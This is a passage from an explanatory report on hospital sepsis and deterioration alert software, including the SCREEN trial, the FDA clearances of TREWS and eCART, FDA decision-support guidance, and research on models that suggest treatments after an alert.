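SCREEN, which Yaseen Arabi and colleagues published in *JAMA* in 2025, took place on wards at five Saudi hospitals between October 2019 and July 2021. Its alert was triggered when a patient had two of the three signs in the qSOFA score within 12 hours: at least 22 breaths a minute, a systolic blood pressure of 100 or less, and an altered mental state. The man with a chest infection described earlier, who scored 6 on NEWS, would not have triggered it, because only his breathing rate qualified.

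At first, the alert ran silently on all the wards. Groups of wards then switched, in random order, to visible alerts, a design known as a stepped wedge. After the switch, the alert went to the patient's nurse and doctor, who were expected to acknowledge it and document their response, according to NEJM Journal Watch. The alert also prompted a bedside assessment and recommended tests and treatment.

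The figures in the table come from Critical Care Reviews, a website that appraises trials. The ratios are relative risks for deaths and vasopressors, and odds ratios for the other outcomes.

| Outcome | Visible alerts (29,442 patients) | Silent alerts (30,613 patients) | Adjusted ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital by day 90 | 3.2% | 3.1% | 0.85 (0.77–0.93) |
| Vasopressor treatment | 2.9% | 2.8% | 0.86 (0.78–0.94) |
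| Intensive care admission | 6.0% | 5.1% | 1.03 (0.94–1.13) |
| Emergency resuscitation call | 1.0% | 0.6% | 1.24 (1.02–1.50) |
| New dialysis or similar kidney support | 4.5% | 3.6% | 1.20 (1.11–1.31) |
| New *Clostridioides difficile* infection | 0.6% | 0.5% | 1.30 (1.03–1.65) |

Almost the same share of patients died with and without visible alerts, and the 15% reduction appears only after adjustment. A stepped-wedge trial always needs some adjustment, because the months with visible alerts come later on average. In SCREEN, the patients with visible alerts were also sicker. Among them, 11.8% had COVID-19 on admission and 22.7% had weakened immune systems, compared with 5.2% and 15.8% of patients without visible alerts.

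A ratio of 0.85 implies that about 3.7% of the patients with visible alerts would have died without them, compared with the 3.2% who did die. The estimated benefit is the difference between these figures, but the first could not be observed. SCREEN's benefit appeared only after adjusting for time, an adjustment that removed an apparent benefit in the Jeddian trial of critical care outreach. Both results can be correct, but SCREEN's depends on whether its statistical model separated the effect of the alerts from that of the pandemic.

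The increases in resuscitation calls and dialysis are a reason for doubt. Some patients whom the alerts saved may have lived long enough to need dialysis. Or the model may not have fully corrected for how ill the later patients were. In that case, the alerts did not cause the extra dialysis, and the true reduction in deaths could be larger than 15%. More aggressive treatment may also have caused harm. These explanations are hard to distinguish using the trial's data.

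Sensible Medicine's *Sepsis Screening Decreases Mortality* criticises the paper for emphasising the relative reduction and never discussing whether the absolute effect matters clinically. It also objects that the conclusion refers to 90-day mortality when the trial counted only deaths in hospital, so a patient who went home on day 10 and died on day 20 counted as a survivor.

### Tests, fluids and antibiotics in SCREEN

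The alerts changed care, but by less than one might expect from a required bundle. The next table covers patients who triggered an alert, whether or not staff could see it.

| Care of patients with an alert | Visible (4,299 patients) | Silent (5,394 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Lactate test within 12 hours | 14.2% | 10.3% |
| Intravenous fluids within 12 hours | 14.4% | 6.8% |
| Blood cultures during the ward stay | 60.3% | 49.9% |
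| New antibiotics during the ward stay | 80.8% | 72.2% |

Nurses acknowledged the visible alerts for 73% of patients and doctors for 72%, but only about one patient in seven had a lactate test within 12 hours. Most patients with silent alerts received antibiotics at some point, so the software could only have increased antibiotic use by a limited amount.

The trial reports that screening 206 patients prevented one death, or about 143 deaths among all the patients with visible alerts. The table implies that roughly 370 more patients received new antibiotics, and 330 more received early fluids, than would have at the silent-alert rates. If the additional antibiotic courses explained the whole benefit, one in every two or three would have saved a life, which is not believable. Earlier doses for patients who would have received antibiotics anyway, and closer nursing, could account for some of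 the benefit. The comparison is also imperfect because 15% of patients triggered an alert in the visible period, compared with 18% in the silent one.

### Other randomised trials

*The Effect of Early Warning Systems for Sepsis on Mortality* (Ein Alshaeba, Marhoffer and Holleck, 2025) pooled seven randomised trials with 3,409 sepsis patients. Its search ended in June 2024, before SCREEN appeared. The odds ratio for death was 0.84, with an interval from 0.60 to 1.18. In the four trials that measured time to antibiotics, patients in the alert groups received them about five minutes (0.08 hours) sooner, with an interval from 26 minutes sooner to 17 minutes later.

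The odds ratio is similar to the results from TREWS and SCREEN, but giving antibiotics five minutes earlier could not produce it. Even if each hour of delay reduced survival by 8%, five minutes would change survival by well under 1%. Either the alerts helped in some other way or, more probably, the estimate is mostly noise. Ein Alshaeba and colleagues rated the evidence as weak and concluded that it does not justify recommending sepsis screening, although the Surviving Sepsis Campaign, which writes the international guidelines, strongly recommends screening.

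The gap between five minutes in the trials and 1.85 hours in the TREWS study shows how much the choice of comparison group matters. Unlike the TREWS study, the trials compared patients whose staff received alerts with patients whose staff did not. However, the trials also tested different alerts, some of which may have been less accurate than TREWS or arrived after treatment had started.

The review *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* describes a cluster-randomised trial of a machine-learning alert in a Thai emergency department. With the alert, 68% of sepsis patients received antibiotics within an hour of arrival, compared with about 60% without it. Three hours after arrival, the difference had narrowed to 5.5 percentage points. The trial is better evidence than the TREWS figures that an alert can lead to earlier antibiotics. The effect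 may differ on wards, though, because emergency staff were seeing these patients for the first time, whereas a ward team usually knows its patients already.

### The cost of unneeded antibiotics

Treating early means treating some patients who turn out not to have sepsis. *Improving Empiric Antibiotic Selection for Patients Hospitalized With Skin and Soft Tissue* (2024) notes that broad-spectrum antibiotics can cause allergic reactions and damage the kidneys or liver. Antibiotics also kill harmless gut bacteria, which allows *Clostridioides difficile* to multiply and cause severe diarrhoea.

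The TREWS figures give a rough idea of how many patients could avoid antibiotics if a doctor evaluated them first. The table compares two hypothetical policies, one that gives antibiotics after every alert and one that gives them only after a clinician confirms sepsis.

| | Treat after every alert | Treat after confirmation |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis treated | 8,033 | 5,388 |
| Patients without sepsis treated | 23,558 | 5,256 |
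| Flagged patients with sepsis not treated | 0 | 2,645 |

If doctors waited for confirmation before giving antibiotics, about seven patients without sepsis would avoid a course for each flagged patient with sepsis who went untreated. Almost half of the confirmed patients did not meet the researchers' definition of sepsis, but many of them may still have needed antibiotics. Pneumonia, for example, requires treatment before it causes organ failure. In practice, some of the 2,645 patients would still be treated, because doctors could prescribe antibiotics without using the TREWS page or might already have done so.

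The Johns Hopkins researchers had no good measure of over-prescription and left the question to later work. Some of the clinicians they interviewed feared that regulators would use such systems to standardise care, pushing doctors to treat patients they did not believe had sepsis.

In SCREEN, new *C. difficile* infections rose by about 1.5 per 1,000 patients before adjustment. The trial's adjusted estimate is about five fewer deaths per 1,000, which would justify the extra infections if that estimate is right, but not if the alerts saved nobody. Infections with bacteria resistant to several drugs fell by 12% after adjustment. Patients in both groups spent about the same number of days without antibiotics, so the alerts did not clearly increase total antibiotic use, even though more of the flagged patients started a course.

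Hospitals can also reduce the harm by choosing a narrower antibiotic. In the INSPIRE trials, doctors saw a prompt in the record system when a patient's risk of infection with a multidrug-resistant organism was below 10%. Healthcare Purchasing News' *Extended-Spectrum Antibiotic Prescription Reduced With Help of Stewardship Prompt* reports that across four randomised trials the prompts helped reduce unnecessary use of the broadest antibiotics. A hospital could combine such a prompt with a sepsis alert, so that patients get an early first dose but not always of the broadest drug.

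### What the FDA cleared

On 30 April 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared the commercial version of TREWS as the Bayesian Health Sepsis Flagging Device, under the number K250680. FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* (2026) shows that the manufacturer applied in March 2025. This type of clearance requires a manufacturer to show that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, but not that it helps patients live longer.

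The existing product was Sepsis ImmunoScore, which the FDA had authorised in 2024. It uses up to 22 inputs, explains its scores with SHAP, and makes a single prediction after a doctor suspects sepsis and orders a blood culture. Bayesian Health's software uses 115 inputs and monitors patients continuously, whether or not anyone suspects sepsis.

The clearance covers adults from arrival in the emergency department, or admission, until they leave acute care. The software shows a "Sepsis Risk High" flag and a summary of factors that may have contributed to it. Clinicians must not use the flag alone to decide whether a patient has sepsis or will develop it within 24 hours. The company has not validated the software in children, maternity patients, patients who had surgery in the past 90 minutes, or trauma patients who are not yet stable.

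FDA (2026) summarises a validation study of 7,732 emergency visits and hospital stays at four hospitals. Physicians reviewed the possible cases and identified 233 with sepsis.

| Measure | Result | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, per visit or stay | 79.4% (185 of 233) | 74.2–84.6% |
| Specificity, per visit or stay | 89.5% (6,715 of 7,499) | 88.8–90.2% |
| Positive predictive value, per flag | 11.7% (221 of 1,895) | 10.0–13.2% |

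The company wanted the lower end of the interval to exceed 80% for both sensitivity and specificity, but only specificity did. The FDA accepted the device on its overall performance, taking into account that only 3% of these patients had sepsis, a much smaller share than among patients whose doctors already suspect it. Counting patients instead of flags, about one in five flagged patients had sepsis.

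The study also does not show how early the flags come. A flag counted as correct if it appeared within 24 hours before or after the onset of sepsis, so a flag at six in the evening would count as a success for a patient whose organs began to fail at noon. Healthcare Dive quotes the company as saying that its system detects sepsis nearly two to 48 hours faster than traditional methods, but the sensitivity of 79.4% is not evidence for that claim.

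The summary also does not report a test of whether the displayed factors help clinicians recognise a wrong flag, although the company did test whether users could understand and operate the software safely.

### Software whose basis a clinician can review

American law exempts some decision support software from regulation as a medical device, and the exemption depends partly on explanation. Congress created it in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance issued on 29 January, sets out four conditions, all of which the software must meet:

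- It does not analyse medical images, signals from laboratory instruments, or patterns from devices such as heart monitors.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's test results or a clinical guideline.
- It supports or makes recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
- It is intended to let the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

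A continuous heart tracing counts as a pattern, but routine vital signs taken at intervals generally do not. A score like CoMET, which analyses heart rhythm, would therefore fail the first condition, but one that uses only a nurse's observations could pass it.

The FDA also considers how soon the predicted event would occur. For example, it does not intend to enforce device requirements for software that predicts a patient's future risk of heart attacks and similar events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test, but it would if the same software predicted an event in the next 24 hours. By that reasoning, most deterioration and sepsis alerts are devices. In its previous guidance, from 2022, the FDA had already listed software that predicts sepsis or patient deterioration as a device, according to TechTarget.

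According to the law firm Frier Levitt, the FDA recommends for the fourth condition that the software or its labelling state the intended use, intended patients and required inputs, and describe in plain language how the developers built and validated the algorithm. This information is closer to what the Johns Hopkins clinicians wanted to know than a list of starred readings is. One emergency physician wanted to see whether the validation patients resembled his or her own.

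Even a good explanation may not let a professional independently review the basis for a software recommendation. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) reports that, in the FDA's view, a professional may be unable to do so if the decision is time-critical. The guidance does not define "time-critical". National Law Review adds that the FDA will also consider how automated the software is.

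The TREWS interviews give some support to the FDA's position, since busy clinicians had little time for the starred readings. But the four conditions in the Act do not mention urgency, and some alerts are simple enough to check in an emergency. A nurse can see in seconds that a qSOFA alert came from fast breathing and low blood pressure. She cannot check a model with 115 inputs that quickly, even if the screen lists the most important ones. A test based on how long the reasons take to review would distinguish between these two alerts better than one based on the urgency of the decision.

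Another legal criterion is whether clinicians can review the basis for a recommendation. Clinicians who used TREWS mostly checked its conclusion instead, by examining the patient. This can be a sound way to catch a false alarm, but it does not show why the software raised the alarm.

The guidance is not legally binding, and regulation lags behind use. Innolitics' *Software Device To Aid In The Prediction Or Diagnosis Of Sepsis* lists only two products in the FDA's category for sepsis prediction, Sepsis ImmunoScore and Bayesian Health's device. The list does not include Epic's widely used sepsis model.

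## From a risk score to a named treatment: eCART

eCART, the most accurate of the six scores compared at Yale, is a general deterioration alert, so unlike a sepsis alert, it does not point staff towards a particular treatment. According to AgileMD (2024), the company that sells it, more than half of high-risk patients deteriorate for reasons other than sepsis. Hospitals that use eCART attach actions, such as more frequent observations, to each level of risk, but leave the choice of treatment to whoever comes to the bedside. Pulick and colleagues have built models that suggest treatments when an alert fires, but have so far tested them only on past records.

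### The score and its clearance

The FDA cleared the fifth version, eCARTv5, in June 2024 for adults on general wards, and Innolitics reproduces the clearance summary. The software starts scoring when staff record any vital sign. It uses only readings that a professional has confirmed, so a loose sensor can't raise the score by itself. Scores run from 0 to 100, and by default 93 marks moderate risk and 97 marks high risk.

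The eCART scale follows specificity, so a score of 93 is higher than about 93% of the scores that were not followed by deterioration. It does not mean a 93% chance of deterioration. In the FDA's prospective data from 205,946 hospital stays, death or transfer to intensive care followed within 24 hours for 8.9% of scores of 93 or more and 14.2% of scores of 97 or more. The screen shows the odds of deterioration beside the score, which should make the score harder to misread.

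The FDA's conditions state that "no therapeutic decisions should be made based solely on the eCART scores", and the FDA cleared eCART under a regulation that covers only devices that do not direct therapy independently. Software that named a treatment would have a different purpose, so it would probably need a separate FDA decision.

Churpek, Carey and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *Multicenter Development and Prospective Validation of eCARTv5* that clinicians still need an explanation of what drives each patient's risk. They add that an accurate score improves outcomes only if it prompts lifesaving action and the deterioration is preventable.

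### Actions at each level of risk

*The Impact of a Machine Learning Early Warning Score on Hospital Mortality* (Winslow et al., 2022) evaluated an earlier, logistic regression version of eCART at four hospitals. A score in the top 5% prompted a physician to assess the patient for intensive care. For a score between the 89th and 95th percentiles, a nurse measured vital signs every two hours and asked a physician to review the treatment plan.

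The seven Yale hospitals use eCARTv5. Becker's Hospital Review's *How Yale New Haven Health uses eCART to support clinicians and patients* reports that nurses first recheck the vital signs, then call the rapid response team if necessary. Each unit receives weekly feedback on how quickly its staff respond and whether they complete the steps. Even the largest hospital usually has no more than 20 to 30 flagged patients at a time.

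### Deaths before and after eCART

Both health systems compared deaths before and after they introduced the score and the required actions.

| | Four hospitals, before | Four hospitals, after | Yale, before | Yale, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths among patients with raised scores | 13.9% | 8.8% | 12.1% | 10.3% |
| Deaths among other ward patients | 0.49% | 0.26% | 0.18% | 0.22% |

At the four hospitals, the adjusted odds of death fell by 40% among patients with raised scores, but they also fell by 47% among average-risk patients, for whom the score required no action. Something else was therefore lowering deaths, and it may explain much of the 40% fall.

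The mix of patients changed too. The published death rates imply that high-risk patients made up about 50% of those with raised scores before the programme and 43% after it. Had the mix stayed the same, 9.9% would have died instead of 8.8%. Early action may have stopped some intermediate-risk patients from becoming high-risk, or the later patients may simply have been less ill. After the launch, nurses rechecked vital signs sooner, and more patients went to intensive care and got there faster. Winslow and colleagues think the transfers explain the benefit, but transfers prompted by the score can't explain the fall in deaths among average-risk patients.

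A conference abstract on the Yale programme, *Multicenter Impact of a Real Time Early Warning System on Mortality*, compares the 12 months before the launch at each hospital with the 12 months after it, excluding a three-month transition. Among flagged patients, whose scores stayed at 93 or above for at least an hour, the risk of death fell by 15% (95% interval 9% to 20%), or 270 fewer deaths by the abstract's calculation. Deaths among the other patients did not fall, so a general improvement in care is a less likely explanation than at the four hospitals.

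However, the share of patients flagged rose from 15.6% to 17.5%. Deaths among all ward patients fell only from about 204 to 198 per 10,000, or roughly 50 fewer deaths in a year rather than 270. The larger figure could still be right if the later patients were sicker. But nurses may instead have recorded more observations, as in New Jersey, so that more patients who were never in danger were flagged. Requiring the score to stay above the threshold for an hour reduces this problem but does not remove it.

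The earlier year also had alerts. Yale New Haven Health replaced the Epic Deterioration Index and the Rothman Index with eCART, so the study compares a new score, new required actions and weekly feedback with older scores.

In a poster on the same programme, *Multicenter Impact of a Real-Time Early Warning System on Mortality*, Edelson, Rhodes and colleagues report much larger figures, with a 42% fall in mortality among flagged patients and 677 fewer deaths. They may have adjusted for risk or defined the group differently, but 677 is more than a third of all deaths in the earlier year, which is hard to reconcile with an overall death rate that barely changed. They also found lower mortality where staff followed the required steps more closely. This supports a real effect, but well-staffed units may both follow the steps more closely and give better care in other ways. Staff also have no time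 to complete the steps when a patient dies soon after an alert.

Dana Edelson, an author of both evaluations, co-founded AgileMD and is its chief medical officer. None of the titles in AgileMD's *Publications* mentions a randomised trial of eCART. The company is sponsoring a study at Yale and two other health systems. The study will compare hospitals that adopt eCARTv5 with hospitals that do not, according to BiotechHunter's *A Rapid Diagnostic of Risk in Hospitalized Patients Using Machine Learning*. Comparing them over the same months would help separate the programme's effect from the effects of other changes, though hospitals that choose to adopt it may differ from the rest.

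### Physicians' review of 3,995 alerts

A model needs examples of the right treatment to learn which one to suggest, but hospital records do not supply them. A record may show that a patient received antibiotics, but not whether an infection caused the deterioration. A model trained on such records would learn what doctors usually do, including their mistakes.

Pulick and colleagues therefore used charts that acute-care physicians had read and judged. Four health systems in the American Midwest each randomly selected 1,000 stays in which eCART had crossed its threshold between 2007 and 2020. Of the 3,995 usable stays, 2,480 contained a true deterioration and the other 1,515 were false alarms. For each true deterioration, the physicians recorded one or more treatments they considered lifesaving.

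The physicians reviewed what happened before and after the alert, including test results and the patient's response to treatment. They could name a treatment the patient never received, for example because he died first. They chose only treatments that would have been appropriate at the time of the alert, but did not say exactly when staff should have started them.

This review avoids one of the distortions that treatment causes in past records. Of the 2,480 patients, 29% later went to intensive care and 14% died in hospital, so at least 56% did neither. A study that counted only deaths and transfers would have classed the alerts for those patients as false, although physicians found that they had all deteriorated.

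A reviewer who knows that a blood culture later grew bacteria will name antibiotics, even if nobody could have recognised the infection when the alert came. No model could reliably predict such a label from earlier data. Whether a treatment is "lifesaving" is also a matter of opinion. At the hospital used for testing, reviewers judged a fluid bolus (a large amount of fluid given quickly) lifesaving for 231 patients, but 46 of them have no bolus on record. Some of the 46 may have died first or had fluids that staff did not record, but others probably recovered without a bolus.

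The paper describes eCART as FDA-cleared, but the version it cites dates from 2014. The median score at the alert was 50, far below the threshold of 93 in the cleared version, eCARTv5, which would therefore flag somewhat different patients.

### Ten treatments and a fourth health system

Pulick and colleagues trained models to predict the ten treatments that reviewers named most often. The models used the values of about 50 variables at the time of the alert, including age, vital signs and blood tests. They give each treatment its own probability, because a patient may need several at once.

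The researchers left treatments out of the inputs because an antibiotic order, as in Epic's original sepsis model, would make the model look accurate without giving the doctor new information. Including treatments would also train the model to reproduce current practice, which the chart review was meant to avoid.

The researchers trained the models on 1,858 deteriorations at three of the health systems and tested them on 622 at the fourth, Loyola University Medical Center. The table gives the average AUROC of five models. The last column covers only patients who had not received the treatment in the 48 hours before the alert.

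| Treatment | Patients who needed it | AUROC, all patients | AUROC, not yet treated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antiarrhythmic (for an abnormal heart rhythm) | 111 | 0.866 | 0.822 |
| Transfusion | 60 | 0.823 | 0.818 |
| Inhaled bronchodilator (opens the airways) | 79 | 0.805 | 0.778 |
| Antimicrobial | 300 | 0.788 | 0.761 |
| Steroid | 29 | 0.733 | 0.770 |
| Fluid bolus | 231 | 0.722 | 0.700 |
| Diuretic (removes excess fluid) | 93 | 0.701 | 0.669 |
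| Invasive ventilation | 53 | 0.671 | 0.671 |
| Vasoactive drug (supports blood pressure or the heart) | 49 | 0.669 | 0.666 |
| Anticoagulant (prevents clotting) | 36 | 0.660 | 0.585 |

The last column matters more in practice, because suggesting antibiotics is of little use to a doctor who has already started them. Accuracy drops slightly for most treatments but falls almost halfway to chance for anticoagulants. Pulick and colleagues suspect that the models were detecting treatment that had already begun. Heparin, a common anticoagulant, lengthens a clotting time that the models use as an input, so the inputs still contained signs of the drug even with the drug order left out. The rise for steroids is probably due to chance, since only 29 patients needed them.

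No type of model was best for every treatment. The AUROC, weighted by how many patients needed each treatment, was 0.781 for a combination of all the models, 0.769 for gradient-boosted trees and 0.755 for logistic regression. A hospital could reasonably accept an AUROC 0.026 lower to use logistic regression, which staff can check more easily. The two recurrent neural networks did slightly worse, and their probabilities matched the observed rates poorly, which would mislead a doctor who saw "60%" on a screen.

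### What the attributions showed

The researchers used Shapley values to see which inputs mattered most for the three most common treatments. For antimicrobials, these were temperature, white blood cell count, heart rate and lactate. For fluids, they were blood pressure, electrolytes (salts in the blood) and heart rate. For antiarrhythmics, heart rate dominated.

A clinician would look at the same variables, and the lists help explain why accuracy varied. The record stores a fast heart rate as a number, but the evidence that a patient needs a diuretic may be fluid on a chest X-ray, which the models could not use. Because heart rate appears in all three lists, an explanation that reads "fast pulse" would not tell a doctor why the software suggested fluids instead of an antiarrhythmic.

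The anticoagulant model relied most on how much the heart rate had varied over the past day, then on the trend and variation in temperature. An erratic heart rate can come from atrial fibrillation, a common reason to give anticoagulants. Temperature's role is harder to explain, and with so few cases the model may have picked up a coincidence.

### Where an alert could bring treatment forward

An alert can speed up only treatment that has not begun. The next table, calculated from Pulick and colleagues' counts at Loyola, shows when patients received the treatments that reviewers said they needed. It omits ventilation because the records did not reliably show when it started.

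| Treatment | In the 48 hours before the alert | Only in the 48 hours after | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vasoactive drug | 8% (4) | 63% (31) | 29% (14) |
| Transfusion | 30% (18) | 48% (29) | 22% (13) |
| Fluid bolus | 39% (89) | 35% (82) | 26% (60) |
| Steroid | 48% (14) | 38% (11) | 14% (4) |
| Diuretic | 57% (53) | 34% (32) | 9% (8) |
| Anticoagulant | 64% (23) | 28% (10) | 8% (3) |
| Antimicrobial | 67% (202) | 30% (89) | 3% (9) |
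| Inhaled bronchodilator | 73% (58) | 22% (17) | 5% (4) |
| Antiarrhythmic | 77% (85) | 21% (23) | 3% (3) |

Vasoactive drugs have the most room for improvement as a share of patients, but they are among the treatments the models predict worst. The models predict antiarrhythmics best, but these drugs also have the fewest untreated patients. Transfusion is predicted well and often delayed, though a doctor who sees a low haemoglobin may not need a model to suggest it. In absolute numbers, antimicrobials and fluids have the most room for improvement, with 171 treatments between them given only after the alert.

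These counts do not show how much time an alert could save, because a drug given ten minutes after the alert counts the same as one given 47 hours later. Some of the wait may also have been sensible, since doctors often try fluids before a vasoactive drug, and many hospitals give these drugs only in intensive care. In those hospitals, an alert might have to speed up the transfer before it could speed up the drug.

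The first column can overstate how many patients had adequate treatment. A beta-blocker that a patient has taken daily for years counts as an antiarrhythmic, even if he has just developed a dangerous new heart rhythm. A fluid bolus from two days ago also counts, although the patient may need another.

### One invented patient, from alert to suggestion

The following patient and her numbers are invented. A 74-year-old woman is on a ward after a hip operation. At 2 p.m. her systolic blood pressure is 94, down from 128 that morning, and her pulse is 112. Her temperature is normal. Her haemoglobin is 71 grams per litre, compared with 102 the day before. Her eCART score passes the high-risk threshold, and the treatment models run on the same data.

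| Treatment | Her predicted need | Share of deteriorating patients at Loyola who needed it |
|---|---|---|
| Transfusion | 62% | 10% |
| Fluid bolus | 55% | 37% |
| Antimicrobial | 30% | 48% |
| Vasoactive drug | 9% | 8% |
| Diuretic | 5% | 15% |

The percentages don't add up to 100 because she may need more than one treatment. Antimicrobials rank third on her list at 30%, but the last column shows that she is less likely to need them than the average deteriorating patient. She is six times as likely as average to need a transfusion. A display that ranked treatments by probability alone would put antimicrobials near the top for almost everyone.

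The nurse rechecks the blood pressure and calls the doctor, who finds that the woman has been passing black stools, a sign of bleeding in the stomach or gut. He orders blood, stops the anticoagulant she has been taking since the operation, and asks for an urgent endoscopy to find and treat the source. The model suggested the transfusion, but it could not have suggested the other two steps because its ten labels do not include stopping a drug or performing a procedure such as endoscopy. The labels are also broad and do not specify a dose. "Antimicrobial", for example, covers antibiotics, antifungals and antivirals.

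### Predicted need and estimated benefit

The woman's 62% is the estimated chance that a physician reading her chart afterwards would call a transfusion lifesaving. It is not the chance that a transfusion will save her life. For treatment k and a patient with data x, the two quantities are

predicted need = chance that reviewers name k, given x;

estimated benefit = risk of death given x without k − risk of death given x with k.

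They can rank patients in opposite orders, as in this invented example for a vasoactive drug.

| | Predicted need | Risk of death without the drug | Risk of death with it | Benefit (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient A, in severe shock | 90% | 80% | 77% | 3 |
| Patient B, blood pressure starting to fall | 35% | 20% | 10% | 10 |

Almost any reviewer would name the drug for patient A, but patient B would benefit more from it. A hospital that prioritized patients by predicted need would treat patient A first.

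Estimating benefit is much harder, because nobody can observe both how a patient does with the treatment and how the same patient would have done without it. Researchers need a randomised trial, or records of treated and untreated patients who were otherwise alike. Records rarely allow this comparison because doctors choose whom to treat, and weighting like that in the Danish study only partly corrects for those choices.

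Labels from chart review are better than a list of what doctors ordered, because the reviewers used medical knowledge about what works and could see whether a patient improved after treatment. But a patient who improves after a steroid might have improved without it, and if physicians share a mistaken belief about a treatment, the labels will contain it. Models trained on those labels can then reproduce the mistake and still have a high AUROC.

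For some treatments, predicting need may still be more practical than predicting benefit. No new trial is needed to show that a patient who is bleeding heavily should have blood, so the difficulty is recognising the bleeding in time. The difference between need and benefit matters more for steroids or extra fluid, because their benefit varies greatly between patients.

### Suggestions for false alarms

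Pulick and colleagues removed the 1,515 false alarms from the data, so the models were trained and tested only on patients who were truly deteriorating and needed some treatment. On a ward, the same software would also suggest treatments for patients who need none.

Loyola's 1,000 reviewed stays illustrate the consequences for fluids. With an AUROC of 0.72, the software might suggest a bolus for roughly 70% of the patients who need one and 38% of everyone else.

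| Patients with an alert | Number | Software suggests fluids |
|---|---|---|
| Deteriorating, need fluids | 231 | 162 |
| Deteriorating, do not need fluids | 391 | 149 |
| False alarm | 378 | 144 |
| Total | 1,000 | 455 |

Only 36% of the suggestions would be right. The true figure could be higher, because patients with false alarms may have more normal readings, but nobody has measured it. Some of the deteriorating patients who do not need fluids need a diuretic, which is nearly the opposite treatment. A fluid bolus could cause respiratory failure in a patient with heart failure.

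Antiarrhythmics carry a less obvious risk. Some false alarms occur because a patient's pulse jumps when he gets out of bed, and the antiarrhythmic model relies most on heart rate. The software could therefore suggest a drug to slow the heart of someone who has just walked to the bathroom. A doctor would probably notice that mistake, but it would be harder to notice in a patient whose heart is racing to make up for blood loss. Slowing the heart could then cause his circulation to collapse.

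The harm of a wrong suggestion differs so much between treatments that one threshold cannot suit all ten. An unneeded dose of an inhaled bronchodilator usually causes little more than a tremor and a faster pulse, whereas an anticoagulant could kill a patient with hidden bleeding. A hospital might show a bronchodilator at a predicted need of 15% and never show an anticoagulant, because the AUROC for anticoagulants among untreated patients was 0.585. Pulick and colleagues leave these harms to later work. They intend the software to advise clinicians, who would remain responsible for the decision, but the sepsis experiments described earlier suggest that doctors reject extreme advice more easily than advice that is only slightly wrong.

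### A trial of treatment suggestions

A trial would need to compare eCART alerts with a suggested treatment to the same alerts without one. Comparing them with no alert would mix the effect of the suggestion with that of the alert. As Schuler and colleagues propose for alerts, the software should calculate suggestions in both groups but show them in only one. As in SCREEN, the researchers should randomise wards instead of individual patients.

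The most direct measure of success is the time from the alert to the first dose of a treatment the patient needs. Physicians who do not know each patient's group would have to review a sample of charts to judge need, as they did for Pulick and colleagues. The sample should include false alarms, and the reviewers should count the unnecessary treatments those patients received, along with harms such as fluid overload, bleeding and *C. difficile* infection. Asking some doctors for their plan before they see the suggestion would show whether the suggestion changed it.

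Recording treatments matters even if the trial finds fewer deaths. In *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality*, a randomised trial of alerts based on heart tracings, 0.2% of high-risk patients died of cardiac causes with the alert and 2.4% without it. High-risk patients in the alert group received more intensive care, but the researchers could not establish exactly how the alert had reduced deaths, so another hospital would not know which part of the response to copy.

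The trial should count deaths among all ward patients over a fixed period, such as 30 days. This is feasible but requires a large trial. If 10.3% of flagged patients die, as at Yale, the trial would need about 13,000 flagged patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a one-tenth reduction in deaths. Yale's seven hospitals flagged about 15,000 patients in a year, so they would need close to two years to reach that number, and longer if the trial randomised by ward.
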